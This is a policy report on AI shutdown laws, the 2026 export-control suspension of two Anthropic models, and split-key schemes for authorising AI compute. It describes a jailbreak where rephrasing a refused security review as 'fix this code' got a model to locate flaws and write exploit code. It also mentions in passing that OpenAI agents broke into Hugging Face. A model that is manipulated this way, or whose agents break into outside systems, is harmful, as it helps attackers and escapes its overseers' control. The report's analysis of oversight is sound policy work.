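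None of this was law by 5 December. Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, and on 23 November he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature meets for only a couple of hours on 7 December, then breaks until 4 January. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, said a special session before then was unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

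The decision will therefore probably fall to Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on 4 January and has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law". Even if he moves quickly, a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority, but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

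Other states are trying weaker methods. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in September Oregon's governor ordered safeguards for the state's own AI purchases, which include considering a kill switch for some systems. A state can require a kill switch in its contracts without creating a new regulator, but this gives it control only over the services it buys.

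### The proposals compared

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | California's 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a House committee | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate | Law | Vetoed in 2024 | Bills drafted, none passed |
| Duty to keep a switch | Yes | Yes | For high-risk systems, once those rules apply | Yes, before training | Yes, with independent checks |
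| Trigger for an official order | An incident has occurred | No official order | "Necessary and appropriate" | No emergency order | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control |
| Decision-maker | Homeland Security Secretary | The company | European Commission | The developer | State officials, if the company does not act |
| Target | Large commercial systems | Advanced models sold in the US | General-purpose models on the EU market | Models that are very expensive to train | Large developers' frontier models |
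| Appeal | Petition to DHS, and federal court | Not needed | Chance to respond first, then EU courts | Not needed | State order applies at once, then court |
| Restart | No conditions set | The company decides | No conditions set | The developer decides | Officials lift the order when the danger passes |

Both federal bills will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Lieu told reporters in November that Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends, and Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also backed a kill switch requirement. If the Act lapses, Lieu would be well placed to reintroduce it because he joins the leadership of the new Democratic House majority in January.

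### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (published on the legal site Lawfare in October) that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified.

The proposals differ most clearly on who decides. DHS would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent, and all three serve the same president. The California plan would give the decision to the state government, whose order could affect a model's users everywhere. Wiblin expects companies to challenge that plan on free speech and due process grounds, and for reaching beyond the state's borders. If a state and the federal government both had shutdown powers, either could keep a model shut down over the other's objection.

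The AI Kill Switch Act is also unclear about what an order would shut off. Its list of required capabilities covers inference and users' access. It mentions shutting down the "technology" but not halting a training run, which SB 1047 covered. An order that stopped customers from using a model might therefore leave the developer free to keep training its successor. The bill also lets DHS identify particular accounts as risks, and an emergency order could include suspending them. Suspending accounts is the narrowest kind of shutdown and usually the least disruptive, but it could also be the easiest to abuse, since cutting off a single newspaper or campaign group would attract less attention than taking down a whole model.

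Whether a shutdown is justified depends partly on the harm it causes. The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but not to the harm the shutdown would cause. DHS must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but the emergency provision doesn't require it to do so again before issuing an order. The California plan's requirement to use the least restrictive measure is better because officials must consider whether something milder would work. Ideally, they would also have to record what they expect the shutdown to interrupt.

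### Challenging an order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. DHS has five days to reply, and if it doesn't, the petition fails. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore spend a week offline and never learn why its petition failed. A company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Federal courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and nothing in the bill removes that power.

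A government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later without violating due process. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The mine's owner could seek temporary relief and get an answer within five days, the same period as in Lieu's bill. That precedent suggests that the 48-hour petition could survive a challenge even though it doesn't pause the order, and that Congress could safely allow orders based on imminent danger if it gave officials a clear standard.

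But as a safeguard, the mining law made an order to stop mining expire after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, and the bill does not state what a company must show to restart its model, so DHS could leave a model switched off by doing nothing. If orders lapsed unless renewed, DHS would have to act to keep a model off, much as an operator must act to keep a licence that expires.

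Customers would have even less protection. Under the bill, only the company that receives an order can petition DHS or go to the appeals court. A hospital that depended on the model would be entitled to a warning "to the extent practicable", but not to a hearing. If the company chose not to contest the order, its customers might have nobody to argue for them.

### A false baseline?

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a mandated kill switch would make AI systems seem safer than they are. A company could install a switch that works in a demonstration, and customers and officials might then assume that its models were under control. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, though Microsoft's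 chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches that people control.

The sponsors reply that they are proposing a minimum. Lieu's office points out that developers of the most powerful models are not currently required by law to be able to intervene when a model behaves dangerously. Lieu describes the bill as a targeted measure that would not dictate how companies build their models, and is separately drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares kill switches to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers with good controls to win more customers.

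Thierer's objection has some force against the bill's current text. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" but does not expressly require them to test it, and the only audit it specifies comes after an emergency order, so a company could discover during its first emergency that its switch didn't work. DHS could require tests in its rules, but it would have 90 days to write them, half the time the bill allows for publishing voluntary standards on how to shut a system down.

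The objection is weaker against California's plan, under which an outside evaluator would check the switch before anyone needed it. Regular drills would give better evidence that the switch works. A company could stop one copy of its model, or its service in one region, while an auditor timed the shutdown and checked which agents, accounts and programs were still active afterwards. Customers could use the same drill to test their backups.

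## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took two frontier models, the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, out of service in one evening. The United States had no AI shutdown law, and the department instead used export controls, which normally govern the sale of goods and technology abroad. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

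### From release to return

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told the government about the Fable 5 launch several times and heard no objection. Government testers had also helped to probe the model's safeguards. The government therefore let the model launch knowing far more about it than it would have learned from a register.

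Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the issue on 11 June during a White House call about something else, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with officials by phone, but a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm.

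| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Open to the public | Open to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives, and Anthropic suspends both models by about 10 pm | Offline | Offline |
| 26 June | A second letter approves some users | Offline | Open to over 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Offline for one more day | Anthropic still discussing wider access with officials |
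| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access is restored | Open to the public | Open to trusted partners |

The controls lasted 18 days, about six times as long as the public had been able to use Fable 5.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not order a shutdown. Under the licence requirement, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they live.

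Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries. But an internet connection shows only roughly where a user is, not their nationality, so it can't be used to distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American at the next desk. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. This also cut off Americans, who were still legally free to use them.

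Given a few weeks, Anthropic might have prevented this by asking business customers to vouch for their staff. The second letter avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of nationalities. Lutnick listed the organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to check anyone's nationality.

The first letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from accessing the models, even if they worked on them. Anthropic could apply this part of the order more precisely, because an employer knows far more about its staff than about its customers. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

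American employees could lawfully have kept using both models throughout, so the order would have been a poor way to contain a model that was dangerous to run at all.

### A letter that reversed the default

The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* objects to the breadth of the letter to Anthropic, which covered every foreign national in the world.

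Before the letter arrived that Friday afternoon, Fable 5 ran unless somebody stopped it. The letter made the service fail-closed in law, because Anthropic now needed a licence to serve any foreign user and did not have one. The hardware had not changed. The government could not switch off Anthropic's servers, and the company could have kept the models running if it had been willing to risk prosecution.

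The letter also had no expiry date, so the models would have stayed unavailable to foreigners indefinitely if officials had done nothing more. Lutnick restored access by dropping the requirement, first for some users and then for all, rather than by granting a licence. In the second letter he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

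Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter that shut down the models had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so a licence to restore the models could have needed more sign-offs than the shutdown did.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

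US export law covers technology as well as goods. Under its deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A chipmaker that shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in Texas may need the same licence it would need to send the drawings to China. Lutnick's order treated access to a chatbot the same way.

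Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be controlling. Model weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign staff and not ordinary users. Some outputs, such as working attack code, might count as information necessary to develop or use another controlled item. Access to the running model, which is what the letter restricted, is the hardest to fit under the law.

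Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objection. A deemed export requires a "release", and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on many of its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. That comparison helps Anthropic, though less so if distillation is now routine, as Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese laboratories suggest.

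The bureau's past advice also counts against the order. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. All three were still on the bureau's website. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to everyone, including Canadians and Koreans. His other authority was a statute on emerging technologies. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether he had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process.

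Many members of Congress evidently thought the law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the bureau regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate has not passed the bill.

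The Act would have removed the strongest objection to Lutnick's order, but it would not have made the order more precise. A cosponsor said the bill was aimed at users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its definition of remote access covers any foreign person. Commerce would still have had to establish that an AI model is an item subject to export law.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The arguments against the order look stronger than those for it, but a company that receives a similar letter would still have to obey or risk prosecution while waiting for a ruling. Kessler told Congress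 that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review that President Trump set up on 2 June.

### What the jailbreak did

Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to do a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. This description comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, who read the research at Anthropic's request.

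Moussouris regards all this as ordinary defensive work. But *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Defenders use such code to check a repair, but attackers can also use it as a starting point for an attack.

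The government considered the jailbreak far more serious than Anthropic did. White House adviser David Sacks said it gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

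The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The company widely named in those accounts denied any such links. According to the same accounts, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 launched. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this played a part.

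Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders can repeat most of the test because the other models were publicly available. The result is good evidence that Amazon had not unlocked a capability unique to Fable 5, but weaker evidence that nobody could have taken the technique further.

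*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two standards for restricting a model. Under the first, a government could restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do. Under the second, a government could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's test is a strong defence under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. The second is easier to administer and allows earlier action, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

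An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell below the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at or above it would need to go through the administration. Commerce published no tests for this rough threshold, and the available figures show no clear gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5. In a simulated attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance, though Mythos 5 was a newer model than the Mythos Preview tested.

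### The price of getting back online

Lutnick's first letter set no published conditions for restoring access, and officials gave different ones to the press. Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which Anthropic could only wait for. According to other accounts, officials asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

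Anthropic chose to patch the vulnerability by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise Amazon's technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. This figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many. If Anthropic is right that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, the gain in safety is hard to see. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and after Fable 5's return she complained that they were still being slowed down.

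Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. No statute backs these promises, and other developers did not have to make them.

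Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a technique lets users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two, but it would score high on the last because newspapers had printed the prompt. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they would have known which facts to argue about, though they might still have disagreed about the danger.

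According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order rested on a much harsher view of the original safeguards than the government's own specialists held. Kessler said the decision reflected a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", but the department has not published the evaluation.

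Amazon's jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first. Approved organisations used it after 26 June while Fable 5 stayed offline. This makes sense if officials were in effect approving the users as well as the model.

### Users, defenders and allies

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Most had had little time to become dependent on it, and the company's older models kept working. The order would probably have done more damage if it had come a year after the release. Some customers still objected. Legion claimed that every day of the outage disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*.

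Security specialists were the loudest critics. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 of them signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. They argued that the order took tools from defenders while attackers could use similar models from elsewhere. Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's research, so the letter is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

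Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that the earlier Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that the Firefox team fixed in a single release, and that by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects. Developers had patched only 97 of those flaws, about 6%. Defenders therefore needed fixes more than new discoveries, and a pause of under three weeks in finding flaws may have done less harm than the signatories feared. But a model that can write patches would also have helped with the backlog.

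None of these accounts identifies an attack that succeeded because of the outage, or one that the outage prevented. The harm to defenders and the benefit to national security are both plausible but unmeasured.

Some critics also expected developers to become less willing to help with government testing. A lawyer quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) asked why a company would cooperate if disputed findings could lead to such drastic action. Anthropic responded by promising more cooperation, which suggests that the threat of another letter outweighed this concern, at least for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

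Allied governments and companies lost access along with everyone else, and the first approvals went only to US organisations. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the order, a US national security memorandum had stated that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security noted that the US government had now made Anthropic cut off US allies in much the same way.

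### How much one obedient case can prove

Anthropic shut the models down about a day after Jassy's warning and less than five hours after the letter arrived. This shows roughly how quickly a government can stop a hosted model when one company controls it and chooses to obey. Restoring access took far longer, even though the weights and servers were intact throughout, because officials and the company had to agree on terms.

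The case is a much poorer guide to stopping an AI that is acting beyond human control. Nobody accused Fable 5 or Mythos 5 of pursuing goals of their own, resisting shutdown or copying themselves elsewhere. The government feared what people might do with the models, so it restricted who could use them, and it knew which company to write to. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were. Restricting use by foreign nationals would not have stopped them.

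## Who should hold the authority to activate

Chip locks, model licences and emergency orders all require somebody to decide what may run. The usual candidates are the developer, the chip maker, a national regulator, a court and a group of states. A government can also divide the decision among several of them, so that none of them can start or stop everything alone.

### Five candidates

The developer knows its model best, because its staff watched it train and can test versions that nobody outside has seen. But it usually loses money when the model is idle. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a developer doesn't always put its commercial interest first, though the company made that decision itself. A developer's board can overrule its managers, and a government can overrule both if it has the legal power.

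Sastry and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest at cloud companies, which profit from granting too much access. They would have regulators set the conditions and cloud companies enforce them.

A chip maker such as Nvidia knows its chips' serial numbers and signs their firmware, so it could easily issue licences. It usually doesn't know what customers are computing, and it wants to sell more chips. That interest can affect the technical advice a government receives. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors a chip-tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had publicly called the requirement "potentially infeasible". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did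 not comment. The chip maker's home government can overrule it through export law. Sastry and colleagues mention that a regulator could decide on renewals and the manufacturer could administer them.

A national regulator can demand information from every developer and compare it with intelligence reports. It has no product to sell, but its officials may want to help their country win an AI race or a friendly company prosper. They may also want to avoid blame, and they are more likely to be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster than for refusing a harmless one, because few people will notice the lost benefits. A president, a legislature or a court can overrule a regulator, though perhaps not quickly.

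Judges have less at stake in the outcome, and higher courts can review their decisions. However, they depend on the evidence the parties bring, and few could assess a training run themselves. Courts already authorise searches and wiretaps one at a time, but they could not do the same for thousands of clusters that each need a new licence every week. Courts are better suited to rarer decisions, such as whether a suspension may continue beyond a month.

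A group of states knows only what its members disclose, and some members may care more about slowing a rival than about making AI safer. Nobody can overrule the group, but a member can leave or disobey. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust to enforce rules on AI.

### Splitting the key

Under k-of-n approval, an action needs the consent of at least k of the n key holders. With a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the five holders can activate a cluster. In the simplest version, the chip stores five public keys and counts the valid signatures on each licence.

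Another version splits one private key into five shares. The mathematics resembles fitting a curve to points. Two points fix a straight line, but one point does not, because infinitely many lines pass through it. A 3-of-5 scheme uses a curve that takes three points to fix. Three holders can jointly produce an ordinary signature without bringing the key together in one place, and the chip needs only one public key. The authoriser can replace a holder by issuing new shares of the same key. Everyone who held an old share must destroy it, because any three old shares could still be used to sign.

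*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how one institution might reassure another by sharing control over the use of its new AI system. The simplest example is a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. If the institutions don't trust the cryptography, they could physically separate the system's components and each keep some of them.

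Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggest that regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the keys for risky training runs. They call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. As a precedent, they cite the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon.

### Always and never

During the early Cold War, the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied airfields in Europe. American inspectors found armed aircraft there with foreign pilots in the cockpit, and a lone 18-year-old American sentry guarding one of the aircraft. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links for US nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent a weapon from detonating until somebody enters the right code. Some early versions split the code between two people, and later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

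Feaver (2017) describes an "always/never dilemma" in his testimony to the US Senate, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, since an enemy might otherwise hope to win by striking first. It must never work without that order. Measures that help with one requirement often make the other harder to meet. For example, giving local commanders the codes in advance protects against a surprise attack on the leadership but makes unauthorised use more likely.

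AI licensing has the same problem. A hospital's approved model should always run, and a forbidden training run should never start.

Feaver also warns of a "paradox of control", in which tight restrictions lead subordinates to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it feared the real codes might not arrive in time. The Air Force has told Congress that it never used such a code to enable a missile. A cloud company that loses customers whenever a signature is late would have a similar motive to hoard licences.

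The comparison with nuclear weapons helps explain how a lock could work, but it is a poor guide to who should control it. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in almost every nuclear-armed state, one head of state has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The locks and codes make other people follow that decision. Two officers who check a launch order verify only that it is genuine, not whether it is wise. Sastry and colleagues want several parties to judge the act itself. A closer precedent is the US-built Thor missile, which Britain hosted around 1960 and which could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key.

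AI chips also need permission far more often than nuclear weapons do. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life at no loss to anyone, but a cluster that renews weekly needs 52 approvals a year, and each failed approval harms customers. The lock on AI chips restrains their owners, whereas the government that sets the nuclear codes also owns the weapons. If a training run is wrongly approved even once, someone can copy the resulting weights to unlocked hardware, where later refusals have no effect.

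### What five signatures can and can't do

Suppose five people or institutions hold keys. Each has a 2% chance of signing a request it should refuse, and a 5% chance of being unavailable when it should sign. Assume for now that the holders fail independently of one another.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a bad request passes if at least three holders wrongly sign. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three sign is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or 0.0077%. Including the chances that four or five sign brings the total to about 0.008%. A good request fails if at least three holders are unavailable. The chance of this, calculated the same way, is 0.12%.

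| Rule | Wrongful activation | Wrongful blocking | Holders needed to stop a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.38% | 0.003% | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 23% | 1 |

The 2% and 5% rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any small error rates. Requiring every signature almost eliminates wrongful activation but makes failed renewals common. If absences vary independently from week to week, a cluster on weekly licences would have about 12 failed renewals a year under the 5-of-5 rule, compared with about a 6% chance of even one under the 3-of-5 rule. Owners could avoid most of these stoppages by applying a few days early and trying again if the first attempt fails.

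The last column gives n−k+1 because, if that many holders refuse to sign, at most k−1 remain, which is one too few. When licences expire, those who refuse can stop everything that is already running, without issuing an order or giving a reason. Each extra signature required to start a cluster therefore means that one fewer holder is needed to stop it. Sastry and colleagues warn that well-intentioned vetoes in other fields have blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the aims the vetoes were meant to serve.

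One remedy is to use different thresholds for different decisions. Starting a new training run might need four signatures, and renewing an existing service only two. A hospital would then lose its model only if four of the five holders refused, but any two careless or corrupt holders could keep a dangerous service running.

The low error rates also depend on the holders being independent. If a falsified test report had a 1% chance of fooling all five at once, wrongful activation under the 3-of-5 rule would rise to about 1%, roughly 130 times the figure in the table, and requiring all five signatures would barely reduce it. A 1% chance of a network failure that cuts off every holder would raise wrongful blocking from 0.12% to 1.1%. A president who can dismiss three of the five holders also undermines their independence, and can in practice start or stop any cluster alone.

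To be independent, the holders must be appointed by different bodies, use different computer systems and have their own sources of evidence. Separate sources of evidence are the hardest to arrange, because each holder must learn enough about a training run to judge it, and the details may be trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove a claim about a run, such as that it stays below a compute limit, without revealing anything else.

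### The danger of concentrated power

Many critics of central activation accept that AI is dangerous but think the authoriser would be dangerous too. Their argument starts with compute, which Sastry and colleagues call an increasingly crucial economic and political resource. The concern is greater for inference than for training, because an authoriser that licenses all inference could switch off the software of a newspaper or an opposition party, while one that licenses only the largest training runs deals with a handful of companies. The best protection is therefore to keep the authority narrow.

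The next premise is that whoever can refuse permission can choose who succeeds. Uniform rules would limit that choice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favours compute thresholds partly because they are objective, so officials would treat every training run above the threshold alike. But whoever sets and revises the threshold could place it just below one company's next model and just above a rival's. Uniform rules also work badly against unforeseen dangers, and officials facing one would ask for discretion.

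Critics also expect some authorisers to abuse the power. Sastry and colleagues cite historical cases in which centralised power suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and led to poor economic decisions. They add that corporations may try to use the state's power for their own ends. Publishing decisions would help, because officials who have to explain each refusal would find it harder to treat similar companies differently. Engineers could design chips to accept only licences that appear in a public log. But a refusal produces no licence, so the log would also have to record every application and how long it was pending.

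Finally, the critics argue that the victims of abuse could not stop it in time. Judicial review only partly solves this, because a company may have to stay offline while it waits for a ruling. A legislature could also make the power expire after, say, three years unless legislators vote to renew it. Officials would then have to justify the power regularly, though the US Congress has repeatedly renewed surveillance powers that it had set to expire.

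If the law has an expiry date and the chips are fail-closed, the chips will still need licences after the law lapses, but nobody will have the authority to sign them. The legislature would have to require the authoriser to unlock the chips permanently before its powers ended. Otherwise, members might feel forced to renew the law just to keep hospitals running.

A few companies already dominate the supply of AI chips and large data centres, so power would remain concentrated even without central activation. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that compute providers were using this power for political ends. A company with a far stronger model than anyone else's might be tempted to use its power that way, and an authoriser might be the only body able to stop it.

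The case against central activation is strong when one official has discretion over all inference, but much weaker when several independent bodies enforce published limits on the largest training runs.

### Depending on another country's switch

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the electronic locks. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons. Pakistan later worried that any American locks it accepted for its weapons might contain a secret kill switch.

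Countries that import AI chips have similar fears. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips, and claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door and argued that a kill switch would itself be a security flaw. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, but the proposal of a tracking law had been enough to give China a reason to distrust American chips.

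A remote switch can also protect the country where the machine is located. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The aim would be to stop China from using the factories. Taiwan would still have to trust ASML, a Dutch company, not to use the switch at any other time.

Refusing maintenance achieves the same result more slowly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Match Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines. An earlier version would have banned the servicing. The bill directs US officials to negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls beyond US borders.

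European governments had mostly discussed such dependence in the abstract until June 2026, when the US directive against Anthropic cut off their access to two Claude models. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, concludes that Washington can use access to AI as a foreign policy tool, unilaterally and with immediate worldwide effect. She asks who decides when a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process.

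A British legal briefing on Mondaq points out that a foreign provider can remotely shut down its service even when it runs in a UK data centre. Anthropic's customers may also have no claim for compensation, because its standard terms let it suspend, without liability, a service that the law prohibits. The briefing advises businesses to consider older models, which governments are less likely to restrict, and to plan for switching to another provider.

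Even a country that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would depend on a foreign authoriser if the chips needed licences.

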